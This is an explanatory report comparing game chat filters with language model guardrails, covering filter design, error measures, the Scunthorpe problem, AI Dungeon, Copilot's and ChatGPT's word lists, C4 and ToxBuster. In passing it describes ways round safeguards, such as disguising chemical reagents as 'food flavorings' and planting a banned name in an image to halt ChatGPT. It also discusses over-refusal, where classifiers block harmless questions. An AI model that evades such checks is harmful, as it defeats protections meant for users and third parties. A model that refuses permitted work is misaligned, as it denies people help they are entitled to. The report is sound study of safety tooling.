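# What two decades of game chat filtering teach about filtering language model output

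## How game chat filters and language model guardrails work

Most multiplayer video games let players type messages to one another, and the companies that run the games usually put a chat filter over those messages. A chat filter is software that checks a message before or after other players see it and may mask, block, rewrite or report it. Game companies have used these filters since the 1990s and still need them. In a survey by the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil-rights organisation, 76% of adults and 37% of children had experienced harassment in online games in 2023, according to *Technologies of Social Safety and Moderation in Multiplayer Online Games* (Romhányi, 2026). The volume of text is also very large. Users of Roblox, a platform popular with children and teenagers, send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, by the company's own count in *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate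 Content on a Massive Scale* (Roblox, 2025).

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer users' prompts with text that can be offensive or dangerous, so the companies that offer them add guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects prompts, output or both, and can stop or change the output. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more loosely, as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce the risk. Game chat filters fit that definition about as well, and game companies have had about two decades longer to see their filters fail. How much of that experience applies to guardrails depends on how similar the two tools are in how they work and where they are used.

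### Four steps

The way they work is the easier half. Nearly any filter, old or new, comes down to four steps:

1. Normalise the text, that is, rewrite it into a standard form, for example by turning digits into letters or removing spaces.
2. Match the text against a list of strings, or score it with a classifier, a trained model that gives a text a score for how likely it is to break a rule.
3. Compare the result with a rule ("no listed string may appear") or with a threshold, the score above which a classifier's verdict leads to action.
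4. Act: let the text through, or mask, block, rewrite or report it.

A player might open a match with the harmless line "Glhf, w8 4 us", meaning "good luck, have fun, wait for us". Normalisation puts the line into lower case, drops the comma, swaps the digits for the letters they resemble (8 for b, 4 for a) and removes the spaces, which produces "glhfwbaus". A filter can check this string against a word list, but it is useless to a human reader because the player used the digits for their sound, not their shape. A classifier needs text closer to what the player typed.

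In the second step, the software looks for each listed string inside "glhfwbaus" and finds none, and the classifier returns a low score, say 0.02. In the third step, the software compares that score with the threshold. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (*Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, 2023) used a threshold of 0.7 when they tested Google's Perspective API, a general-purpose classifier for abusive comments, on game chat. Since 0.02 is well below 0.7, the software delivers the line unchanged in the fourth step.

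If the score had been 0.9, the outcome would have depended on the game. Roblox has long replaced blocked text with a row of hash marks. Since 2026 it has also rewritten some profanity, so "Hurry tf up!" may reach the other players as "Hurry up!", according to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). The choice of action is separate from the quality of the detection, so two games with the same classifier and threshold can treat their players very differently.

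### Designs used in games

The strictest design is a menu of approved phrases, which leaves no free text to check. Such a menu is one form of allowlist, a term for either a list of the only strings allowed or a list of exceptions that a blocklist must let through. Disney introduced a menu of this kind, SpeedChat, with its children's game Toontown in 2002. Players chose a subject and then a ready-made sentence from a submenu, as a former Disney consultant recalls in *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007).

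A blocklist, a method about as old as chat menus, is a list of banned strings. The crudest filters look for those strings anywhere in a message, even inside innocent words. More careful ones use regular expressions, which are patterns that can cover several spellings at once or match a word only when it stands alone. Modern systems still use this method because a person can write a new rule quickly. Roblox keeps a rule-based component so that it can block new kinds of offending text within minutes of an outside event.

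Classifiers that read one line at a time came next. Developers train them on messages that people have labelled as acceptable or not, so the score depends on more than whether a message contains a particular string. Roblox built its rule-based filter more than a decade before 2025. Around 2020, it introduced a classifier based on the transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models.

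The most recent of these designs, ToxBuster, also reads the chat history. Yang and colleagues built it at the game company Ubisoft and McGill University. It takes in as many of the preceding lines as fit, dropping the oldest first. It also receives labels for each line's writer, the writer's team, and whether the line went to that team or to everyone. The history and labels improved its results on two Ubisoft games, Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor, but made no significant difference on a third game, Dota 2. This may be partly because the Dota 2 data contained only messages sent to everyone.

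Newer designs seldom completely replace older ones. Roblox now runs rules and small specialised classifiers, and it uses very large models, which can use more context, for messages that the small classifiers classify with low confidence.

### Designs used for language models

Developers can change how a language model writes, an option game companies don't have with their players. They train the model to decline certain requests, and it may then need no filter for much of what it receives. These refusals do not follow the four steps. There is no separate score to inspect and no threshold to adjust, so changing the behaviour means retraining the model or giving it different instructions. Training can also cause over-refusal, in which a language model or guardrail declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers therefore test for both unsafe answers and over-refusal.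 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on biology questions, without any guardrail, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers on 94.3% of the most severe prompts and avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of the benign ones.

Language model guardrails also use word lists and patterns. In the rule-based guardrails that Dong and colleagues describe, a developer specifies what the output may not contain, and software checks each reply against those rules and blocks it or shows a preset warning. If a reply fails a check, Guardrails AI can write a corrective prompt so that the model tries again. Guidance AI can restrict the model, as it writes, to text that fits a pattern or to a choice among options the developer has listed. This last method closely resembles Toontown's phrase menu, though developers mostly use it to get correctly formatted output.

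The main tool for filtering open-ended conversation is a separate classifier. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers began by applying ordinary content-moderation classifiers to model input and output, including the Perspective API, which Yang and colleagues also tried on game chat. Those classifiers had fixed categories and handled long texts poorly. Later guardrails are often language models trained to label prompts and replies. Nandwana and colleagues, who work at Roblox, built one of these, so at least one company now makes both game chat filters and language model guardrails.

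These classifiers differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the prompt and can stop a request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the reply. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted the exchange design after attackers had persuaded models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier may find nothing wrong with such a reply because it does not read the prompt. The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in small batches as the model produces it, each time together with the prompt.

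Showing a classifier the prompt can lead it to ignore the reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, trained a guardrail that reads both, then tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had largely learned to score the prompt. In the training data, 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token (a word or piece of a word), so the prompt alone was nearly always enough to predict the label. A second round of training, on examples built around these errors, was part of a recipe that cut false alarms on six standard tests by 38%.

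Timing also matters because chatbots display a reply while still writing it. A guardrail that waits for the end may flag the harmful part after the user has read it, and holding back the whole reply makes the user wait. Lenin and colleagues therefore score every token as it appears. Their guardrail signals a stop when a single token scores at least 0.975 or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold is meant to catch short harmful answers, and the lower one gradual drift. The opening of a reply is often ambiguous, however. "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. Streaming thus allows two errors that a filter for complete messages cannot make. The guardrail may stop a reply that would have remained safe, or stop an unsafe one only after the user has seen the unsafe part.

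Some guardrails use an even earlier signal, from inside the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller related model, OpenAI uses classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token. If the activations suggest that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the display while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

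Companies layer these designs, much as Roblox does with its chat filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists its layers as trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how the large developers screen their traffic, finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all check both the prompt and the reply, and increasingly also the calls that a model makes to outside tools. Cost leads many operators to use a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement back to image recognition in 2001.

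### Measuring errors

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is acceptable text that the filter treats as a violation. A false negative is a violation that the filter lets through. Suppose that a filter checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 break the rules, with these results:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
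| Acceptable texts | 18 (false positives) | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Three measures follow from the table.

- Recall is the share of real violations that the filter flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real violations: 90 of 108, or about 83%.

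The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the filter flags, which here is one in fifty. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is five in six.

A filter's precision and recall can differ widely. When Yang and colleagues ran CleanSpeak, a commercial keyword and pattern filter, on chat from Rainbow Six Siege, its precision was 67% and its recall 29%. About two thirds of its flags were correct, but it missed most of the abuse. False alarms and misses can also both be fairly low. Nandwana and colleagues checked the language model GPT-4o against human experts' labels and found a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%.

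Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 means the filter flags fewer texts, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Lowering it does the reverse. Roblox trains its systems to reduce false negatives and accepts that some harmless messages will be removed. Cunningham and colleagues started from a target refusal rate, setting the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. That figure includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so it is not quite a false positive rate, though it comes close when nearly all the traffic is harmless.

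Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce one kind without increasing the other as much, the developer has to improve the scores themselves, which usually means new training. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers so broad that they caught almost every biology question and sent it to a less capable model. It then wrote more detailed rules for the classifier, made new training data from them and retrained it. In the company's tests, these diversions fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be misused. Anthropic does not report recall before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much detection was lost, if any.

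### When a failure carries over

Game chat filters and language model guardrails share the four steps and the error measures, but they may not fail in the same ways. From here on, this report treats a failure as carrying over if its cause is present in the new setting, not merely because the symptoms are similar. For example, a chat filter and a guardrail may both block the same harmless sentence, the filter because a few letters match an entry on a list and the guardrail because its training examples were lopsided, so correcting the list would not fix the guardrail. If the cause is present but nobody has reported the failure, the record from games is a reason to look for it. The answer will often be a matter of degree, since a cause may be present in some products and absent from others.

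Whether a cause is present depends a good deal on the setting, and here games and language models differ in several respects.

| | Game chat | Language model output |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A player | A model, in answer to a user's prompt |
| Who reads it | Other players, often strangers and sometimes children | Usually the person who wrote the prompt |
| Whether the reader wants it | Usually not, if it is abusive | Usually yes, since the reader asked for it |
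| What the harm is | Mostly harm to people in the conversation: insults, threats, sexual approaches to children, disclosure of personal details | Often harm to people outside it, such as help with weapons or computer intrusion; sometimes harm to the reader, such as encouragement of self-harm |
| How long the texts are | A few words | Often several hundred words |
| Whom the company can punish or retrain | It can warn, suspend or ban the player, but cannot retrain one | It can retrain the model, and can restrict or ban the user |

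Lines of game chat are much shorter than language model answers. In the three games that Yang and colleagues studied, lines averaged between 2.4 and 4.0 words. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to two sets of health questions averaged 1,764 and 3,228 characters, which is roughly 300 to 550 English words.

The row on harm draws on records of real chat and on company policy. Researchers from two Arizona universities audited about two million messages from four popular Roblox games and found that the filter had missed attempts at grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse it), threats of violence and references to self-harm, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*. The heaviest safeguards in OpenAI's system card concern biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which would mostly harm people outside the conversation.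 OpenAI may also suspend or ban an account that keeps seeking help with such attacks, and its model Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk.

The columns describe the typical case, and both have exceptions. A user may ask a model for an insulting message and send it to someone who did not ask for it. A model that browses the web takes in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Roblox's rewritten chat fits both columns, since a player and an AI system each contribute to the sentence that other players read.

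## Innocent text blocked by letter matching: the Scunthorpe problem

The simplest filters search for forbidden strings of letters, so they also block the many innocent words that contain them. Programmers call these false positives the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name has an obscenity in its second to fifth letters. The problem is hard to eliminate because each of the usual fixes lets some abuse through or blocks other kinds of innocent text.

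### How the matching works

Suppose a player types "Hello team, nice assist" in a game whose blocklist contains "ass", "hell" and "shit". The filter converts the line to lower case, then checks at each letter whether the text starting there matches an entry. It finds "hell" in "Hello" and "ass" in "assist". If the game masks matches with hash marks, the other players see "####o team, nice ###ist". The filter has followed its rule correctly, because the rule is to match sequences of letters whether or not they form a whole word.

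The usual fix is to require word boundaries. In regular expressions, `\b` marks a boundary, the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character or the start or end of the text. The pattern `\bass\b` matches "you ass!" but not "assist". It also misses "dumbass" and "asses", so somebody has to add every compound and ending to the list. Because an underscore counts as part of a word, the pattern misses "you_ass" too. Word boundaries also don't help when a listed word appears whole in innocent text, such as "Hell" used as the name of a village in Norway.

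Alternatively, the developer can keep the substring search and add a list of exceptions, so that the filter ignores "ass" inside "assist", "class" and "grass" but still catches "dumbass". However, developers can list only the exceptions they think of or hear about. A dictionary supplies ordinary words but not surnames, small towns or the invented names common in games, and people with an unlisted name usually find out when the filter rejects it. Developers also have to search for new exceptions each time they add an entry to the blocklist.

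Both repairs depend on knowing where words begin and end, and normalisation often removes that information. Players who want to swear may type "s h i t", so the developer has the filter delete spaces before it matches. "It's hit the wall" then becomes "itshitthewall", which contains the blocked word. The filter has no word boundaries left to check, and a list of exceptions would have to cover pairs of words. Ten thousand common words form 100 million ordered pairs. A program could search them all in advance for accidental matches, but each pair added to the exception list would give players another way to write the swear word. Converting digits to letters causes similar errors. If 4 becomes "a" and 5 becomes "s", the filter blocks a player who asks for 455 gold, because "455" becomes "ass".

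The table shows what three versions of the filter do with the same four messages.

| Message | Substring search | Whole words only | Spaces and punctuation removed, then substring search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nice assist" | Blocks (wrong) | Allows | Blocks (wrong) |
| "you dumbass" | Blocks | Allows (wrong) | Blocks |
| "s h i t" | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Blocks |
| "it's hit the wall" | Allows | Allows | Blocks (wrong) |

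Every column has errors. A more careful design checks the original text for whole words, then makes a second pass that joins only runs of single letters. This catches "s h i t" and leaves "it's hit the wall" alone, but misses "sh it" and many of the other respellings that players invent. Usernames, web addresses and file names run words together, so a filter that covers them has to search inside longer strings or miss most of what it is looking for.

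### The record, from AOL to Shub-Niggurath

The problem takes its name from a 1996 incident in which the internet provider AOL's registration program rejected Doug Blackie's home town, Scunthorpe. RISKS Digest (1996), a long-running bulletin on computer failures, reports that after discussions with AOL's staff in Dublin, Blackie found that the program would accept "Sconthorpe", and AOL announced that it would use this spelling for the town from then on. According to Tedium (2016), a spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company was working on a fix. The same issue of RISKS Digest refers to earlier reports of filters that had trouble with "couples" and "xxx".

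Several well-known stories come from games, but some are weaker evidence about letter matching than the retellings suggest. In 2010 Microsoft suspended Josh Moore, 26, from its Xbox Live gaming service because Moore's profile listed the location as "fort gay WV". Fort Gay is a town of about 800 people in West Virginia. Moore offered customer service the ZIP code, but the employee warned that Xbox Live would cancel the account if Moore restored the name. The suspension lasted a few days, and Moore lost a place in a team competition because of it.

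No automatic filter was involved in this case, though lists of filter blunders often include it. CBS News' *"Fort Gay" Gamer Suspended over "Offensive" Name* reports that someone complained about the profile and a human agent agreed with the complaint. Stephen Toulouse, who ran enforcement for Xbox Live, explained that agents received complaints without context, such as who the player was, and judged only the language. Microsoft's rules let players use "gay" to describe themselves. With only the text to judge, the agent made the kind of error people expect from a blocklist, and a better matching rule would not have prevented it. Microsoft lifted the suspension and changed its training for agents.

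The League of Legends story is doubtful in a different way. In January 2014, players of this online battle game claimed that British internet providers' new pornography filters were blocking its updates. They pointed to two files, VarusExpirationTimer.luaobj and XerathMageChainsExtended.luaobj, whose names spell "sex" across the end of one word and the start of the next. The capital letters show a human reader where the words divide, but a filter that first converts everything to lower case loses that information.

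The file names illustrate the mechanism well, but the blocking itself remains unconfirmed. Riot, the game's maker, said it had no reported incidents, according to PC Gamer's *League of Legends players claim UK's anti-porn filter may prevent patching*. ISPreview's *PC League of Legends Gamers Blame UK ISP Porn Filter* (2014) describes tests in which the game updated normally on BT, Sky and TalkTalk with their filters switched on. BT and Sky filtered by domain name, not by file name. ISPreview thought a router, a firewall or a provider in another country was more likely to have caused the original trouble.

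A recent case shows people changing their words to suit filters that belong to somebody else. In October 2026 Chaosium, a publisher of tabletop games, announced that its planned board game *Call of Cthulhu: Old Ones Origins* would rename Shub-Niggurath, a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, as Shub-Gorath. Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*, quotes the company's reasons. Chaosium mentioned the Scunthorpe problem by name and wrote that the word "sometimes triggers automatic content filters" on the platforms where people promote and discuss its games. It also wrote that some people might find the name hurtful, especially given Lovecraft's racism, so filters were only part of the motive. (Chaosium has since halted the game for unrelated reasons, as Chaosium's *Old Ones Origins board game* announces.)

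Scholars agree that Lovecraft did not derive the name from the racial slur it resembles. The name shares only the opening letters of the slur's usual spelling, so a filter would catch it only if its list included a shortened stem or a misspelling, which developers add to stop players from getting around the full word. Chaosium did not say which platforms had blocked what. It had no way to change the filters, so it changed the name, much as AOL had done thirty years earlier.

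### AI Dungeon, 2021

The fullest account of a crude filter on a language model also comes from a game. AI Dungeon, which the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019, is a text adventure without a fixed plot. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. From July 2020 the game ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

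Latitude had already tried its own word lists. An optional safe mode removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words, and some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the remaining suggestions relied on analogy and euphemism. For a while in 2020, players also noticed a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect", before Latitude dropped the filter.

In April 2021, OpenAI said, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* is somewhat different. It says Latitude learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and contacted OpenAI itself. Latitude could then either build its own filters in very little time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and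 fantasy violence. It believed that OpenAI might shut the game down, so it built a filter quickly. Utah Business dates the test version to 26 April.

Complaints followed within days. Wired reported that some players could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player says the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the word "fuck". In another of this player's stories, whose main character was a mother, the filter kept the model from mentioning her children at all, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that these flags were errors. Players also posted scenes that the filter should have caught but missed.

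Latitude did not publish its rules, so the cause of any single error can only be inferred. The company calls the system a "simple filter", and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a blocklist that covered both the players' text and the model's. The reported errors would fit a rule that treated any age or any word for a child as a sign that a child was in the scene. Matching only whole words would not have fixed such a rule, because "8-year-old" is a complete expression in its ordinary spelling, and whether it refers to a child depends on the noun after it. With an exception for laptops, the rule would still have flagged the ages of cars, wine and whisky.

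The penalties did more damage than the warnings. The first version of the filter banned accounts automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some players by mistake. Players in game chat write the messages they are banned for, but in AI Dungeon the model had often written the offending text. Players discovered unsafe material in the stories that Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, or train it further, for this game. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data, so the game kept producing forbidden scenes unprompted.

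Latitude's staff also read flagged stories, which upset players who had thought of their adventures as private. One player found a security flaw in the game, used it to download stories, and reported that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting explicit content. That count also relied on matching words, so it is rough, but it suggests that a false flag could easily have shown an employee somebody's private erotica. Latitude ended the manual review in August 2021.

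The same month, Latitude changed what happened after a match. OpenAI by then required Latitude to use OpenAI's own filter, but under a new agreement, Latitude's models answered requests that triggered the filter instead of the game blocking them. Techdirt's study explains that these models were slower but let the player continue. This helps even if the matching doesn't improve, because a false positive now slows the game rather than stopping the story. Anthropic diverts biology questions from Claude Fable 5 in much the same way.

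It is less clear whether the detection itself improved in 2021. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, says that a classifier replaced the original filter at the end of July and that false positives went up. This is weak evidence, though a classifier built in a hurry could well do worse than a word list. Latitude, which has since changed its main AI supplier, says that players now rarely have trouble with its filters.

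### Other word lists around AI products

Latitude used a crude filter because it needed one almost immediately. Other AI companies have also used word lists, which are quick to extend.

In 2021, GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests program code, had a list of 1,170 blocked words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list in the product, stored as hashes, which are codes that are computed from the words but do not directly reveal them. According to NYU's *Banned*, Copilot would neither respond to the listed words nor suggest them. Most of the attention went to entries that were not swear words, including "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

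A hashed list is best suited to matching whole words, because matching parts of words would require the program to compute a code for every stretch of letters in the text. Copilot's list was therefore unlikely to block "Essex" for containing "sex". It did block words that have ordinary uses in programs, such as the name of a country in a table of postage rates. In a GitHub discussion titled *Copilot stops working on gender*, users reported that the assistant stopped making suggestions when it reached that word. One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary fields in a product database. The users guessed, reasonably, that a list of banned words was the cause.

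In late November 2024, users noticed that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT break off with an error message. They soon found other names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble for developers who used the same company's models through its programming interface, so the block was in the ChatGPT product and not something the models had learned.

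ChatGPT's block on certain names probably began with a legal threat. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, went to prison for bribery. OpenAI settled the matter in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, dates the filter to that settlement in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Turley, a law professor, had also complained publicly after ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal involving him. People can only speculate about why the remaining names were blocked. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had made no request to OpenAI. OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer", saying that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. Its spokesman added that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

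Neither standard repair works for personal names, because many people can share one. Matching only whole words doesn't help, since the filter has already found the complete name. An exception can't separate innocent text from forbidden text when the two are identical. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had faced blocked payments and disrupted travel for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether this had anything to do with ChatGPT's block on the name.

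Such a list also has a weakness that matters much more for a language model than for game chat. A player who types a banned string normally loses only that message. ChatGPT reads documents and images from third parties, so anyone who knows a banned name can plant it there. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, wrote "David Mayer" in faint type on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page the same way.

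Outsiders know only partly how much of this filtering is still in use, because companies seldom publish their lists and people tend to discover an entry by triggering it. The evidence about Copilot's 1,170 words dates from 2021. The name "Jonathan Turley" still stopped ChatGPT in April 2025, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group that regards the block as censorship. Roblox still used rules in its chat filter in 2025. The large AI developers now rely mostly on classifiers, whose false positives, including over-refusal, come from training, not letter matching.

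### Word lists on training text

Word lists have also affected what models learn. The best-documented case is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers assembled in 2019 to train the language model T5. They discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. Staff at the picture agency Shutterstock had compiled that list only to keep such words out of search suggestions.

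In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined what the list had removed. Using software to estimate each page's dialect, they found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, against about 6% of those in White American English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, including many with nothing offensive in them. In a large sample of the removed pages, only about a third were mainly sexual. Much of the rest concerned subjects such as medicine, law and politics.

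A single listed word removed a whole page from C4, a greater loss than a masked chat message, and longer pages were more likely to contain one. The writers never learned of the removal and could not appeal. The filtering may also affect guardrails, because a classifier is less equipped to recognize innocent uses of a word if the model it is built on was trained on few of them. C4 is several years old, and the developers of today's leading models disclose little about how they clean their training text, so outsiders cannot tell how common the practice still is.

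### Why banning tokens repeats the problem

A developer can also try to prevent a word before the model writes it. At each step a language model computes a score z for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j

To ban a token, the software adds a large negative number to its score, z, before converting scores to probabilities. OpenAI has offered developers such a setting, called logit bias, with a minimum of −100. Adding −100 divides exp(z) for that token by about 10^43, so the model will practically never output it.

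A token ban blocks a piece of text that may be a whole word or only part of one. If a model's vocabulary includes the token "ass", the model may use it as the insult, to begin "assess" or to finish "embarrass", and the ban interferes with all three. The model can still spell the insult with the tokens "as" and "s". Vocabularies often have separate tokens for the same letters with a capital or a leading space, so the developer has to find and ban each of these too. Models also divide words differently, so a list of banned tokens for one model won't work for another with a different vocabulary.

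Word boundaries and exceptions cannot fix this method, because the software has to decide before the word is complete. When the model is about to choose "ass", the software cannot yet check whether "ess" or a space will follow. Some tools let developers ban a sequence instead, so that the model cannot choose "s" straight after "as". This blocks the alternative spelling, but also every innocent word that the model would build from the same two pieces.

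These false positives are also harder to notice than those of a chat filter, which leaves a row of hash marks. Banning a token shifts its probability to the remaining tokens, so the model may write "evaluate" where it would have written "assess", and the reader sees no sign of the change. Such a substitution hardly matters in an essay, but it is an error in a quotation, a surname or a line of code.

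Checking the text after the software has joined the tokens is safer. The system can hold back the last few characters until a word is complete. If it finds a match, it can return to an earlier point and have the model try again. Word boundaries and exceptions then work as they do in a chat filter, with the same gaps.

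## Harsh words meant harmlessly, and harm done in polite words

A filter can recognise every word in a message and still misjudge the message. "Kill him" is ordinary teamwork in a shooting game but might be a threat anywhere else. Neither word boundaries nor a list of exceptions would help, because the filter has correctly found "kill", a word the developer listed. A message can also do harm without a single rude word, by mocking a player, grooming a child or explaining how to make a poison.

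### One line, two meanings

Players of a team shooting game might type any of these lines, and each has an innocent use and an abusive one.

| Message | Innocent use | Abusive use | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill him" | A player points out an opponent | A player urges the team to turn on a teammate who made a mistake | Who "him" is |
| "you're trash lol" | A friend teases a friend, who answers in kind | A stranger writes it to a beginner for the fifth time | The relationship, the replies and the earlier lines |
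| "nice shot" | The teammate has just hit an opponent | The teammate has just missed for the fourth time | What happened in the game |

A blocklist containing "kill" and "trash" blocks the first two lines and allows the third, regardless of what the players mean. A classifier that processes one line at a time does somewhat better, because it can learn which use is more common. If 98 of every 100 players who type "kill him" mean an opponent, the classifier learns to allow the line and misses the other two. More training on single lines cannot remove those two errors, because the harmless and harmful lines are identical, so the developer has to give the classifier information beyond the line itself.

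### What chat history added to ToxBuster

ToxBuster, Ubisoft's classifier, reads each line together with earlier chat. It builds on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that takes in at most 512 tokens. Its training data consists of about 194,000 lines from Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, *ToxBuster*, 2023). Three annotators read each line with all the earlier chat of the match in view and marked the shortest run of words that fell into one of eight categories, such as threats, insults, hate and spam.

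The annotators had all played the game recently, so they knew how players normally use "kill him". But they did not see what happened in the match, so a mocking "nice shot" looked like praise to them unless somebody's reply showed otherwise. A model trained on their labels would learn the same mistake. The annotators also often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.47 and 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

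ToxBuster uses an input format adapted from question answering. The chat history replaces the question, the current line replaces the answer, and the model labels only the current line. The writer of that line is always player 0, and the other players are numbered by how recently they wrote. The model can therefore learn patterns of exchange, such as one player repeatedly answering another, without learning anyone's name.

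On Rainbow Six chat, ToxBuster had a precision of 83% and a recall of 84%. Google's Perspective API had 75% and 24%, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on online comments, had 63% and 30%. The gap in recall is probably smaller than it looks, because ToxBuster's figures are averages over all classes, weighted by size, while the figures for the older tools seem to count only the abusive lines. Harmless lines make up 68% of the data, so a model that labelled every line harmless would have a weighted average recall of 68%. ToxBuster's recall was 92% for harmless lines, 54% for insults and 23% for threats.

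Comparisons between versions of ToxBuster don't have this problem. In an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes, Yang and colleagues gave the model more and more context:

| What the model reads | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The current line only | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Also the same player's earlier lines | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Also lines from the player's team | 80.5% | 80.1% |
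| Also the other team's lines to everyone | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Also labels for writer, team and audience | 83.0% | 83.6% |

Including chat history added a little over four points, and more than half of that gain came from other people's lines. This makes sense if a message is abusive partly because of how it fits into an exchange. Of the labels, the writer's number helped most, and the team label hardly helped.

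Misspelling caused far more of ToxBuster's remaining misses than context did. Yang and colleagues read 100 lines labelled abusive that ToxBuster had missed. Misspelling caused 65 of the misses, 25 lines contained implicit racism, sexism or ageism, and only 5 depended on the surrounding context. In the last 5, the annotators had marked swear words that nobody had used abusively. Of 100 lines that ToxBuster had flagged but the annotators had not, only 25 were clearly harmless. Most of the others contained sexual remarks or mentions of racial groups that another annotator might well have marked.

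Training on game chat also gives a model some context, because it learns what players normally say. ToxBuster's developers warn that it may therefore score a phrase as neutral even if it would be a threat in everyday life. The neutral score is right for "kill him", but this tendency makes real threats harder to find, and the Rainbow Six data contained only 618 examples of them.

Yang and colleagues also tried the model on a week of Rainbow Six players, with a threshold at which 90.0% of its flags should be correct. It flagged 82.1% of the players who had been reported for their chat and 26% of the other players. Because only 5.5% of all players had been reported for chat, about 85% of the flagged players had no such report. Those flags may still be correct, because many players never report abuse and the game accepted only one reason per report. A player who both cheated and swore would probably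 be recorded as a cheater.

Still, the 82.1% is little evidence of whether ToxBuster can distinguish an insult from a joke. To reach 90% precision on the labelled data, it had to miss all but 14% of the hateful lines, 1.2% of the insults and 0.3% of the threats, though it still found 67% of the spam.

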